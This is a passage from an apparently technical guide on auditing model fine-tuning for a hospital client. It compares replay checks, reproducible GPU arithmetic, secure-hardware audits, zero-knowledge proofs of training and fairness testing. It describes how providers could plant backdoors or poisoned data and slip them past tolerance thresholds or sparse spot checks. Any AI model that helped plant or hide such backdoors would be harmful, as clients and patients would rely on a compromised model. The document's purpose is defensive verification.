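A checker that allows small differences can accept a forged training record. Suppose it accepts any result within 0.1 of the recorded weight, and honest training moves the weight by at most 0.04 per stretch. A cheat who wants to move the weight from 2 to 3 can skip the training and record 20 stretches that each raise the weight by 0.05. Even if the checker's replay lowers the weight by 0.04, the difference is only 0.09, so the stretch passes. Checking the largest updates can also help the cheat, who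 could train honestly for a few large updates and fake all the small ones.

Tightening the threshold would reject honest providers whose hardware differs from the checker's. Longer stretches of training need a looser threshold, because small numerical differences build up. Su and colleagues measured how much an attacker could exploit this tolerance. They chose 100 examples for which a model scored the right answer only slightly above the second-best one, then pushed its training towards the second-best answer as strongly as the checker's rule allowed. The table shows how many of the answers changed under a distance threshold like Proof-of-Learning's.

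| Steps per replayed stretch | Qwen3-4B, language model | BERT-large, text classifier | ResNet-152, image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

This attack does less than a general backdoor, because it only had to change answers that were already close. Even so, the image classifier's threshold was too loose to stop it when the checker repeated one training step at a time.

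### Why two GPUs give different answers

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and combines their partial results. Different types of GPU have different numbers of processors and amounts of fast memory, so they split the same sum differently. The same code can therefore produce slightly different weights on different types of GPU after the first step, and the difference grows because each step starts from the previous one's result. Srivastava and colleagues got identical models when they repeated training on the same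 type of GPU with the right settings. Models trained on different types could be about equally accurate overall but disagree on many individual examples.

If a checker could remove these differences, it could compare hashes instead of using a threshold, and it would detect even a tiny change to a repeated step.

### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues train with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between GPUs' results first appear in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails to remove them when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. For example, if the provider's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The provider therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

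The method produced identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and for the 117-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2. The provider's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times. After compression, the rounding records took up about 18 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 91 for ResNet-50. Saving all of GPT-2's weights at every step, as a strict version of Proof-of-Learning would require, takes more than 140 times as much space. Still, 10,000 steps of GPT-2 would produce 180 gigabytes of records, even though the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded decisions per step.

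A dishonest provider could record false rounding decisions, but the auditor follows them only where its own value is close to a rounding boundary. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this leaves the provider too few choices to plant a specific backdoor, though they say the question needs more study.

The auditor repeats the whole run, so it would also catch a single altered step. If the final hashes differ, the auditor and the provider compare their checkpoints from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half where the runs diverged, and so on. With a checkpoint at every step, about 14 comparisons would find the first disagreement in 10,000 steps. A judge could then settle the dispute by repeating only that step.

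### A referee for two providers

Arun and colleagues, mostly at the computing company Gensyn, make the arithmetic reproducible. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum. Their software, RepOps, lets a GPU work on many entries at once but always adds each entry's terms in the same order. The fixed order leaves part of the GPU idle, which slows training.

| Job | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
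| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Training Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

In the Verde protocol, the client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the model if they return the same hash. If the hashes differ, a referee finds out who is wrong. The client can act as referee itself because the referee has very little to compute.

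Suppose each provider sends the hashes of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints from a 10,000-step run. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ, which narrows the dispute to 100 steps. Both providers repeat those steps and send a hash of the result of each, so the referee can find the first step where they disagree. The providers then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation within that step. The referee finds the first operation where the providers start from the same numbers and get different results, and does that calculation itself. Even in a large model, this takes only tens of megabytes of memory.

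With 100 checkpoints per round, the providers repeat about 1% of the training during a dispute, but they must store a few terabytes of checkpoints for an 8-billion-weight model. With 20 per round, they repeat under 6% and store a few hundred gigabytes.

The result is guaranteed to be correct if at least one provider is honest, but the referee can't detect cheating if all the providers collude. Two LoRA runs with RepOps would cost about 4.5 times as much as one ordinary run, which is expensive for a company that trains large models but perhaps not for the hospital. One ordinary pass over the hospital's letters takes about 40 minutes on a fast GPU, so the two RepOps runs would take three hours in total. RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers, but even if that made the runs ten times slower, they would take little more than a day. It also works with only one GPU per provider so far.

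### Measuring the disagreement

Su and colleagues allow for differences between GPUs by measuring how large they are in honest training. Before the job, someone trains briefly on several types of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. During an audit, a committee repeats a stretch of training and computes one gradient at its own final weights and another at the provider's. It checks the whole spread of differences between the two gradients. For example, the median difference must stay below one limit and the largest below another. The limits are three times the differences seen in honest training.

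Proof-of-Learning uses a single distance, which can hide a large change to a few numbers. If a million numbers each differ by 0.001, the distance is 1. If an attacker then changes one of them by 0.5, which is 500 times the normal difference, the distance rises only to about 1.12. A limit on the largest difference would catch this if the committee checked that number, but it may check only a random sample to save time.

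None of the 100 chosen answers changed under OVIG's limits, even with stretches of 2,000 steps. The committee also caught every case in which the provider dropped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, secretly used less precise arithmetic or altered the input. But these results cover only the stretches the committee repeated. In the recommended set-up, it repeats 5% of all stretches, so it would miss sabotage in a single stretch 95% of the time.

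Su and colleagues calculated that a five-member committee would add 14.3% to the computing for a million-step run that trained 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. With 2,000-step stretches, the provider would have to store 46 gigabytes, compared with about 91 terabytes if it saved every step. These figures exclude the work of setting the limits.

Honest providers usually pass, but limits set on one dataset can be too strict for another. In the worst case tested, the committee would have wrongly rejected 1.1% of stretches. At that rate, an audit of 25 stretches would fail an honest provider about a quarter of the time. A hospital should therefore have the limits set on text like its own.

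### A fingerprint at every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids storing most checkpoints. A checking program runs on the trainer's machine, takes a fingerprint of the weights at every step, and repeats a random 1% of the steps. It chooses these steps only after recording their results.

To make the fingerprint, the program multiplies the weights by a fixed, much smaller matrix and hashes the result. For example, if the weights are 3 and 4 and the matrix entries are 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If someone raises the first weight to 3.1, the result becomes 5.06. To keep it at 5, they would have to change both weights, for example to 3.8 and 3.4. In a real model, a cheat would have to change many weights, which makes the change easier to detect in other ways. Liu and Sharma tried to design such changes for a model with 100 million weights, and the fingerprint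 still exposed every altered model they report.

The largest model tested had two billion weights. Training took at most 19% longer and used 11% more memory. The program also records hashes of the training text, so a client can later check whether a given passage was in it.

Liu and Sharma detected almost all added, removed or swapped text at levels known to poison a model, but their tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. If a provider slipped 250 poisoned documents into 250 different steps, a client who repeated 1% of the steps would catch it about 92% of the time. If the provider packed them into five steps, the chance would fall to about 5%.

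The practical version also works only if the provider can't tamper with the checking program. Its code is scrambled to make tampering difficult, but no special hardware protects it. Liu and Sharma mainly want to make research papers more trustworthy, and scrambled code may be enough to stop a researcher from exaggerating. But a malicious provider with full control of the machine has more to gain and can study the program for as long as it likes.

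### When the provider keeps the model

A fine-tuning service that won't reveal its weights can't give its checkpoints to an outside checker. In the auditing system that Jin and colleagues designed for this case, a secure processor at the provider repeats the chosen part of the training and tells the client only whether that part passed.

A large model may not fit in the processor's protected memory, so the system divides the training into blocks. One block might cover four layers over eight training steps. The provider stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the client. Neighbouring blocks share a boundary, so the provider can't change the output of one block without also changing the input of the next.

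Fine-tuning took 18% to 36% longer for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 11% to 28% longer for a Qwen model with 14 billion. Storage is a bigger problem. For 2,048 training examples, the Llama model needed 131 to 201 gigabytes. If storage grows in proportion to the number of examples, one pass over the hospital's 20,000 letters would need at least 1.3 terabytes. Checking one block took 21 to 76 seconds, and several secure processors can work at the same time.

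The client can choose which blocks to check based on the attack it fears most. If the provider swaps in poisoned examples, they must enter through the model's first layers, so the client can look for them in the input blocks. Jin and colleagues calculate that if the provider poisoned 10% of the examples, checking a random 20% of all blocks would have only a 36% chance of catching it, while checking 10% of the input blocks would have a 98% chance. But if the provider altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, the client would have to check half of all the blocks for a 50% chance of noticing.

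The numerical tolerance seems less of a problem here than in Proof-of-Learning. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a provider had to change the weights by far more than the normal error to plant a backdoor. But they assume that the secure hardware works. A provider that can forge an attestation with an interposer could also forge the result of every check.

### The 2026 systems compared

| System | What the checker sees | What it can catch | Cost |
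|---|---|---|---|
| OVIG | Training data, settings and selected checkpoints | Altered or skipped work in the stretches it repeats | 14% more computing when it repeats 5% |
| Training Witnesses | Starting and final models, hashes and a few weights | Undeclared data or updates in repeated steps; most swaps of weights between steps | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| SciCheck | Training data, settings, statistics and selected checkpoints | Faked or altered stretches that it repeats | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |
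| Auditable fine-tuning | Client sees hashes and results; secure processor sees data and weights | Altered or skipped work in the blocks it repeats | 11% to 36% more time; at least 131 GB per 2,048 examples |

SciCheck's overhead comes mainly from a complete training run that the checker does for comparison, and from building the statistical detector on top of it. The spot checks themselves took under 1.5 seconds. The models had at most 500,000 weights, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones. SciCheck also rejected 4.4% of honest runs on its image classifier, where GPU differences required a loose threshold.

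All four systems are new and were tested by their own designers. Their overheads can't be compared directly, because the tests used very different models and repeated very different shares of the training.

### Checking only the end of training

*VeriDL* (Dong, Zhang and Wang, 2021) describes a way to check whether training had finished, without repeating the earlier steps. The provider reports the model's error at the end of training and again after one more round, with a cryptographic proof that it calculated both errors correctly from the client's data. If the two errors are almost equal, the model has stopped improving, or converged.

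The proof was small, at most 25 megabytes, and caught all the faults that Dong and colleagues simulated, such as random outputs from 1% of the neurons. But they tested only simple, fully connected networks, and convergence doesn't show how a model was trained. A model with a hidden backdoor can also converge on ordinary data. An honestly trained deep network may fail the test, since training often stops before convergence.

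VeriDL was meant to let a third party do the checking without seeing the data. The checker gets the code $g^x$ instead of each value $x$, where $g$ is public. This gives little protection to something like a patient's age, because the checker can compute the code for every age from 0 to 120 and look for a match. The proof also contains the weighted sums that enter the network's first layer, and the checker knows the weights. With 14 measurements per patient and at least 14 neurons in that layer, the checker could usually solve for all the measurements.

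### Who should do the checking?

The hospital could repeat some of the training. Suppose it fine-tunes a public model with 8 billion weights using LoRA, on 16 letters of 500 tokens per step. Each checkpoint needs only the LoRA matrices and their running averages, which take up about 80 megabytes for 100 pairs of the thin matrices described earlier. If the provider saves a checkpoint every ten steps, it stores 80 gigabytes, and the hospital downloads less than 5 gigabytes to check 30 random ten-step stretches. A graphics card that does ten trillion operations a second could repeat those 300 steps in a little over three hours, if the model fits in its memory.

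Repeating some of the steps would catch most lazy providers. To be sure of catching a saboteur, the hospital would have to repeat all 10,000 steps. That would take about four and a half days on the same card, and a hospital able to do it could have trained the model itself.

An outside checker has the computing power, but usually has to see the letters. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the client trusts the auditor, and suggest using a non-profit organisation or a competing provider as auditors. With Verde, both providers receive all the data. OVIG's committee needs the training data too, and Su and colleagues say that their audits don't keep it private. Each extra checker could also leak the letters, so it would need the same kind of privacy agreement as the provider.

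A hospital that sends differentially private synthetic letters can give them to any number of checkers without weakening its patients' protection, although the model may learn few of the hospital's specific facts. If the model needs the real letters, the hospital can have a secure processor repeat the steps, or ask the provider for a zero-knowledge proof that it trained as agreed.

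## Can the provider prove that it trained as agreed?

To check a training run by repeating it, someone other than the provider has to see the hospital's letters. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids this by giving the extra work to the provider. After training, the provider computes a proof, a file that lets a checker confirm that the provider followed the agreed steps without seeing the letters or the weights. The checker could be a regulator or another hospital.

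Before training, the hospital commits to its letters and their order, and the provider commits to the starting model. Afterwards, the provider commits to the finished weights. The proof shows that the agreed program, run on the committed letters from the committed starting model, produces the committed final model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list four properties that a proof of this kind needs:

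- Completeness means that an honest provider can always produce a proof that passes.
- Soundness means that a cheating provider has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, unless it can break the underlying cryptography.
- Zero knowledge means that the checker learns that the statement is true, but nothing else about the hidden letters or weights.
- Succinctness means that the proof is short, and that checking it takes much less work than the training did.

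The training program is usually public. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs don't hide the training procedure, because the checker has to know which procedure the proof is about. The proofs therefore don't help a client keep its hyperparameters private.

### Proving one matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Suppose the provider claims that

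$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

To avoid repeating the work of a whole training run, the checker can verify the matrix multiplications with sumcheck, a method that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992.

The checker picks the numbers 3 and 2 at random. It treats the two rows of the first matrix as points on a line. Row 0 is (1, 2) and row 1 is (3, 4), so "row 3" is (7, 8). The columns of the second matrix are (5, 7) and (6, 8), so by the same rule "column 2" is (7, 9). The checker also extends the claimed product to row 3 and column 2, which gives 121. If the product is right, 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 must equal 121.

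The provider now has to prove this sum. It sends a formula that gives the first term when $t$ is 0 and the second when $t$ is 1:

$$(7+t)(7+2t) = 49 + 21t + 2t^2$$

The checker confirms that 49 + 72 = 121, and then picks another random number, say $t = 4$, for which the formula gives 165. The provider opens one number from each committed matrix, extended to the same point. These numbers are 7 + 4 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15, and their product is 165, which matches the formula. If the matrices are secret, the provider can prove that 11, 15 and 121 match its commitments without showing the matrices to the checker.

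Suppose the provider had claimed 20 instead of 19 in the top left corner. The extended product would be 123, so the provider would need a false formula whose values at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ add up to 123, such as $50 + 21t + 2t^2$. At $t = 4$ this gives 166, which doesn't match 165. Two different formulas of this kind can agree for at most two values of $t$, and the provider has to send its formula before it learns which value the checker will pick. In real proofs, the checker picks from about $2^{255}$ numbers, so a lucky guess is practically impossible.

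Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so the example's two terms took one round, and matrices 4,096 entries wide take 12. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider adds random masks, because a formula such as $49 + 21t + 2t^2$ would otherwise reveal something about the secret numbers. The provider can also compute the checker's "random" choices by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the checker doesn't have to be online.

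### Looking up the difficult functions

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but softmax also needs exponentials. For these, the two sides agree on a table of rounded inputs and outputs. One row might give 0.37 as the exponential of −1. The provider proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

Suppose that the table has three rows and that a random formula has turned them into the single numbers 9, 5 and 2. If the model used the second row twice and the third row once, the provider commits to the counts 0, 2 and 1. The checker then picks a random number, say 10, and compares two sums:

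$$\frac{1}{10-5}+\frac{1}{10-5}+\frac{1}{10-2} \;=\; \frac{0}{10-9}+\frac{2}{10-5}+\frac{1}{10-2} \;=\; 0.525$$

The left side has one term for each value the model used, and the right side has one for each row of the table. If the provider made up an exponential that turned into 4 instead of 5, the left side would be about 0.492, and no set of counts would make the two sides equal except for a few unlucky choices of the random number. The provider can prove both sums with sumcheck without revealing which rows it used.

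### Joining thousands of steps

The proof for one training step covers the loss, the gradients and the update. It links the commitment to the old weights with the commitment to the new ones, which the next step has to start from. Each step's proof can also show that the previous step's proof passes its check. The last proof then covers the whole run, so the hospital could check that one instead of checking 10,000 proofs one after another.

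*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) uses this technique in a system called Kaizen. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen's proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training was.

### VeriML

Early researchers thought that proving every step would take too much computation. In *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the provider proves only some steps, which the client picks at random after training. The client chooses the seed that determines the batches. The provider sends the client a short fingerprint of the weights after each step and saves occasional checkpoints. When the client picks a step, the provider repeats the ordinary training from the nearest earlier checkpoint up to that step, then proves the step. The client checks that the fingerprints of the weights before and after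 the step match those it already has.

The client is as likely to catch cheating as it is with replay, so it would probably miss a few altered steps. The advantage over replay is that the client computes little and never sees the weights.

Keeping the weights hidden matters because a client that saw them could take the model and refuse to pay. VeriML handles the exchange like this:

1. The provider encrypts the model and sends it to the client with a hash of the key.
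2. The client places the fee in a blockchain transaction that pays whoever presents a number with that hash.
3. The provider presents the key to collect the fee, and the client uses the key to decrypt the model.

These three steps don't show that the encrypted file holds the model the client checked. Zhao and colleagues assume that a provider cheats only for profit and has no reason to deliver a fake once it has done the work. But a provider would have a reason if a rival had paid it to plant a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the delivered model's performance, but a backdoored model can pass such a test.

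VeriML also simplifies some of the arithmetic. For logistic regression, a basic method for yes-or-no predictions, it replaces the usual S-shaped curve with the formula $-0.004x^3 + 0.197x + 0.5$. For an input of 1, the formula gives 0.69 instead of 0.73. The provider has to train with the same formula, or its results won't match the proof. Zhao and colleagues found that the changes made little difference to accuracy.

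### Proving every step

Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of a whole training run in 2023, but only for logistic regression. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, the commitments for a model with about 1,000 weights took an hour, and the 350-megabyte proof took another ten minutes.

Proofs of training for deep networks soon followed. *zkDL* (2023) used graphics processors to prove each update of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights in under a second. Kaizen was tested on VGG-11, an image network of about the same size, with batches of 16 images. An early version took 22 minutes per step, and Liang and colleagues list a later time of 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes. At that speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. The hospital's letter-writing model has 800 times as many weights as VGG-11. ZKAudit, another system from 2024, took 328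 seconds per step on a smaller image network.

In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) have the provider prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one, rather than prove each training step. In the earlier ridge regression example with a penalty of 1, the gradient is $12w - 16$. If the provider delivers a weight of 1.3, the gradient is −0.4, and dividing its size by 12 shows that the weight is about 0.033 away from the best value. The provider has to prove only this one gradient calculation, however many steps training took.

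This works because ridge regression has a single best answer. A language model has no such answer to compare with.

### Proofs for LoRA fine-tuning

LoRA suits these proofs because most of the model's weights stay frozen, so the provider can commit to them once and use the same commitment at every step. VeriLoRA, published in 2026, proves that the forward pass, gradients and update were computed correctly for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested it on a single 80-gigabyte A100 GPU.

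| Model and text length | Proving one step, seconds | Checking it, seconds | GPU memory, GB | Slowdown from plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 64 tokens | 38 | 12 | 14 | 5,000 times |
| 7 billion weights, 512 tokens | 76 | 18 | 19 | 9,000 times |
| 7 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | 253 | 40 | 40 | 11,100 times |
| 13 billion weights, 512 tokens | 95 | 20 | 27 | Not given |
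| 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | 327 | 47 | 56 | Not given |

If each training step used one of the hospital's 500-token letters, proving a single pass over all 20,000 would take about 18 days on this GPU. Each proof needs only the data from its own step, so the provider could split the work among 100 GPUs and finish in just over four hours, but the bill would still be for 18 days of GPU time.

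The hospital would also need about four days to check the 20,000 separate proofs, at 18 seconds each. An ordinary graphics card that does ten trillion operations a second could repeat the whole pass in about half a day, if the model fits in its memory. The proofs save the hospital work only if the provider combines them into one or the hospital checks just a sample.

Proving only a sample of the training steps looks practical. If the provider proved 30 random steps, as in VeriML, it would need 38 minutes, and the hospital would need nine minutes to check them. That should deter a provider that wants to save money by skipping much of the training.

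Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) do combine the steps in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. They report that proving each step of 2,048 tokens takes 17 to 31 seconds, and that the final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes under 200 milliseconds to check. The hospital could fit four letters into each step, so proving one pass would take one to two days. The system also commits to each training text's source and licence. It can enforce quotas on how much of each source the provider uses and hide which examples went into which batch.

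These times are 8 to 15 times shorter than those Xia and colleagues measured for VeriLoRA with texts of the same length. Akgül and colleagues used two to four GPUs, which accounts for some of the difference. A small model would account for the rest, but Xia and colleagues list the size of Akgül and colleagues' model as "not reported". The hospital shouldn't plan around the shorter times until someone has repeated the measurements on a model of known size.

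### Where the time goes

GPUs are fast at multiplying 16-bit numbers, but proofs based on elliptic curves use numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every value that the model computes. For one VeriLoRA step with a 7-billion-weight model, these values and the related calculations take up about 2.9 terabytes. They fit on one GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

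Xia and colleagues found that no single part of the work dominates. In VeriLoRA, proving that the frozen weights match their commitment takes about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length. Proving the same for the intermediate values takes 6 seconds at 64 tokens and 55 seconds at 2,048. Lookups take another 27% to 39% of the time. A chip that sped up only one of these tasks would therefore have a limited effect. Most of the special hardware that Xia and colleagues reviewed had never been tried on a machine-learning model.

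While trying to speed up zkLLM, a system that proves a language model's answers were computed correctly, they also found a flaw in its code. The version they were using accepted proofs even after someone had changed the model's weights, because the code never tied the values of the weights to the statement it was proving. The code has to be as sound as the mathematics, so a client that relies on a proof also relies on whoever wrote the checking program.

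### Real GPU arithmetic

All of these systems prove calculations with whole numbers, because their mathematics can't handle the rounding that GPUs do. The provider has to train in the same simplified arithmetic, or the proof will cover a slightly different model from the one it delivers. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, the simplified arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by 2% to 3%, which the hospital might well accept.

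*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to prove the arithmetic that the GPU actually performed. During training, the provider would hash each layer's inputs and outputs and publish the hashes. An auditor would later pick a training step at random. The provider would repeat that step on ordinary GPUs and prove that randomly chosen entries match both the hashes and the GPU's rounding rules. Devices on the network would record what the machines sent each other, so that the provider couldn't invent a run.

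The design is meant for training the largest models from scratch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the GPUs would have to produce exactly the same result every time. The estimate doesn't include producing the proofs. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 problems that someone would have to solve first.

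### Proving that training was private

A proof can also show that a provider running DP-SGD added the noise. The first such proofs were slow. Liang and colleagues list about 100 hours for Confidential-DPproof to prove the private training of a logistic regression model with 41,000 weights. The auditor had to stay online throughout. VeriDP, from 2026, proves for each step that the provider shrank every example's gradient and added the declared noise. Xia and colleagues report proving times of 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for networks with up to 11 million weights. At the slower speed, a pass over 20,000 records would take about two days. Memory is the main obstacle to larger models.

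The proof also has to show that the noise was random. Otherwise, the provider could pick values close to zero. To prevent this, the hospital and the provider can each commit to a secret number, reveal both, and use the sum as the seed for the noise. As long as at least one of them picks its number at random, neither can control the seed.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) uses an idea similar to Tan and colleagues'. Training runs in phases, each ending near the best answer to a slightly different problem. The checker has to confirm how close each phase came to that answer, but not how the provider got there, because the closeness determines how much noise is enough. In a test on distinguishing handwritten zeros from other digits, training took less than 20 seconds on an old gaming GPU, and verification took hours.

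### Proving a test score instead

Since proving a training run is so expensive, Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model does on a test. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this verifiable testing, as opposed to verifiable training. With zkLLMPoT, it would go like this:

1. The hospital decides how to score the model, for example by its loss, and which scores are acceptable.
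2. The provider commits to the finished weights.
3. Only then does the hospital choose the test letters and send them to the provider.
4. The provider runs the model on the letters and proves the score.

The order matters because a provider that knew the test letters in advance could train the model to do well on just those letters. After step 2, the provider can't change the weights.

For a test text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. The provider must also commit to the weights once, which takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models and roughly half an hour for the largest. Liang and colleagues timed only the model's main operations, separately and on artificial numbers, and added up the times, so a complete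 proof would probably take longer.

The proof takes the same amount of computation whether the model trained for ten steps or ten million, because it doesn't cover the training. It shows that certain weights get a certain score, however the provider obtained them. A backdoored model could therefore pass, and so would a model trained for only 3,000 of the agreed 10,000 steps if its score was good enough. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. If the hospital had accepted anything below 1.05, the provider could have stopped early.

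If the hospital receives the weights, it can run the same test itself and doesn't need the proof. zkLLMPoT is more useful when a fine-tuning service keeps the model, or when the hospital wants to convince an outsider without handing over the model.

zkLLMPoT and VeriLoRA rely on elliptic curves for their commitments, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 might allow a provider to forge proofs. Commitments made only from hashes would avoid this risk. Xia and colleagues tried a hash-based commitment on a single block of a language model, which made proving about a third faster and the proof seven times larger. They found no hash-based system that could prove a whole language model.

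### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof doesn't show that the data and the starting model were safe to use. If someone at the hospital had slipped 250 poisoned letters into the files before the hospital committed to them, honest training would plant the backdoor and the proof would still be valid. The proof would also be valid if the public model the provider started from already contained a backdoor. Commitments to the source of each text can show where a bad letter came from, but not that it is bad.

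A provider can plant the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described by tampering with only the random numbers used in training. The proof should therefore show that every random choice, including the order of the letters and the starting values of the LoRA matrices, came from a seed that the hospital supplied or helped to generate.

The provider can also still read everything, because it needs the letters and the weights to write the proof. Zero knowledge hides the letters only from the checker. In principle, the provider could train on encrypted letters and prove that it did so correctly, but such proofs are still far too slow. It is more realistic to train and write the proof inside secure hardware. A provider that broke into the chip could read the letters, but it still couldn't fake the training, because the proof doesn't rely on the chip being secure.

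## How can the client check that the model is accurate and fair?

A valid proof of training shows that the provider followed the agreed steps, but the model may still perform poorly. The easiest way to check is to test it on examples the provider has never seen. The hospital can hold back some notes before it uploads the rest. It should hold back every note for the patients it chooses, because a dialysis patient's next letter may be almost identical to one in the training data. Notes its doctors write after the provider delivers the model are even better, since the provider can't have trained on them.

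Suppose doctors read 1,000 of the model's letters and find 900 acceptable. The hospital can then be 95% confident that the true acceptance rate for notes like these is within about two percentage points of 90%. This check would expose a lazy provider whose model fell well short of the agreed quality.

The test can easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects one note in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of turning up in 1,000 notes, and a single bad letter would lower the score by only 0.1 points. If the fault appears only when a note contains a secret trigger phrase, the test will almost certainly miss it, and some backdoors can escape every efficient test.

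An average can also hide poor results for a small group. Suppose 1% of patients need an interpreter, and the model writes acceptable letters for only 50% of them but for 90% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 89.6%. The hospital has to compare the rates for the two groups to notice the problem.

### Two definitions of fairness

Most research on fairness deals with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Demographic parity requires the model to approve two groups, $a$ and $b$, at the same rate. If $\hat Y = 1$ means approval and $S$ is the applicant's group, the group fairness gap is

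$$\left|\Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid S = a] - \Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid S = b]\right|$$

Equalised odds compares only people with the same true outcome $Y$, which here is whether they would repay. It requires

$$\Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, S = a] = \Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, S = b]$$

both for people who would repay ($y = 1$) and for people who wouldn't ($y = 0$). The table shows a bank's decisions on 100 applicants from each group.

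| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, approved | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Would not repay | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, approved | 8 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| All approved | 56% | 38% |

The bank satisfies equalised odds exactly, but its demographic parity gap is 18 points. It can't fix this without giving something up. Let $r$ be the share of a group that would repay, $t$ the approval rate among those people, and $f$ the approval rate among the rest. The group's overall approval rate is

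$$rt + (1-r)f = f + r(t-f)$$

If two groups have the same $t$ and $f$ but different $r$, their overall approval rates match only when $t = f$. The bank would then be equally likely to approve people who will repay and people who won't, which makes the model useless. The contract therefore has to state which definition applies and how large a gap it allows.

To check for fairness, the hospital first has to reduce each letter to a yes-or-no result. For example, it could check whether each letter lists all of the patient's current medicines, then compare the rates for patients who did and didn't need an interpreter. Doctors should check the letters against the patients' notes rather than against old letters. If the old letters about patients with interpreters were vague, a vague new letter would score well for matching them.

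### How many people does a fairness test need?

Suppose the hospital wants to know the gap to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If it tests $n$ people from each group, and the true rates are $p_a$ and $p_b$, the margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n} + \frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when both rates are 50%, where it equals $1.96\sqrt{0.5/n}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $n = 0.5 \times (1.96/0.05)^2 \approx 768.3$, so the hospital needs 769 people per group.

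If one group is 1% of the population, the hospital would need roughly 76,900 random records to find 769 of its members. About half as many would be enough if the smaller group contributed most of the error, since the larger group's rate would be almost exact. But it's much easier to pick 769 people from each group, if the records show each person's group. Doctors would need about 77 hours to read all 1,538 letters at three minutes each.

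A small group may have too few people to measure the model's accuracy precisely. If 200 of the hospital's 20,000 patients needed an interpreter, testing the model on all 200 would still leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The hospital could detect a gap of 20 points but could not reliably detect a gap of five.

### Making an unfair model look fair

Accuracy is a poor guide to fairness even when nobody cheats. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict people's income level from census data. One was 80.5% accurate with a gap of 13.8 points between men and women, while another was 79.7% accurate with a gap of 0.7 points. A provider paid only for accuracy would deliver the first model.

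A client can also make the opposite mistake of checking only fairness. On records about whether defendants reoffended, the team's fairest network had no measurable gap between ethnic groups but was only 52% accurate, compared with 67% for the team's least fair network. A model that gives everyone the same answer always has a gap of zero, so the client should set limits for both accuracy and fairness.

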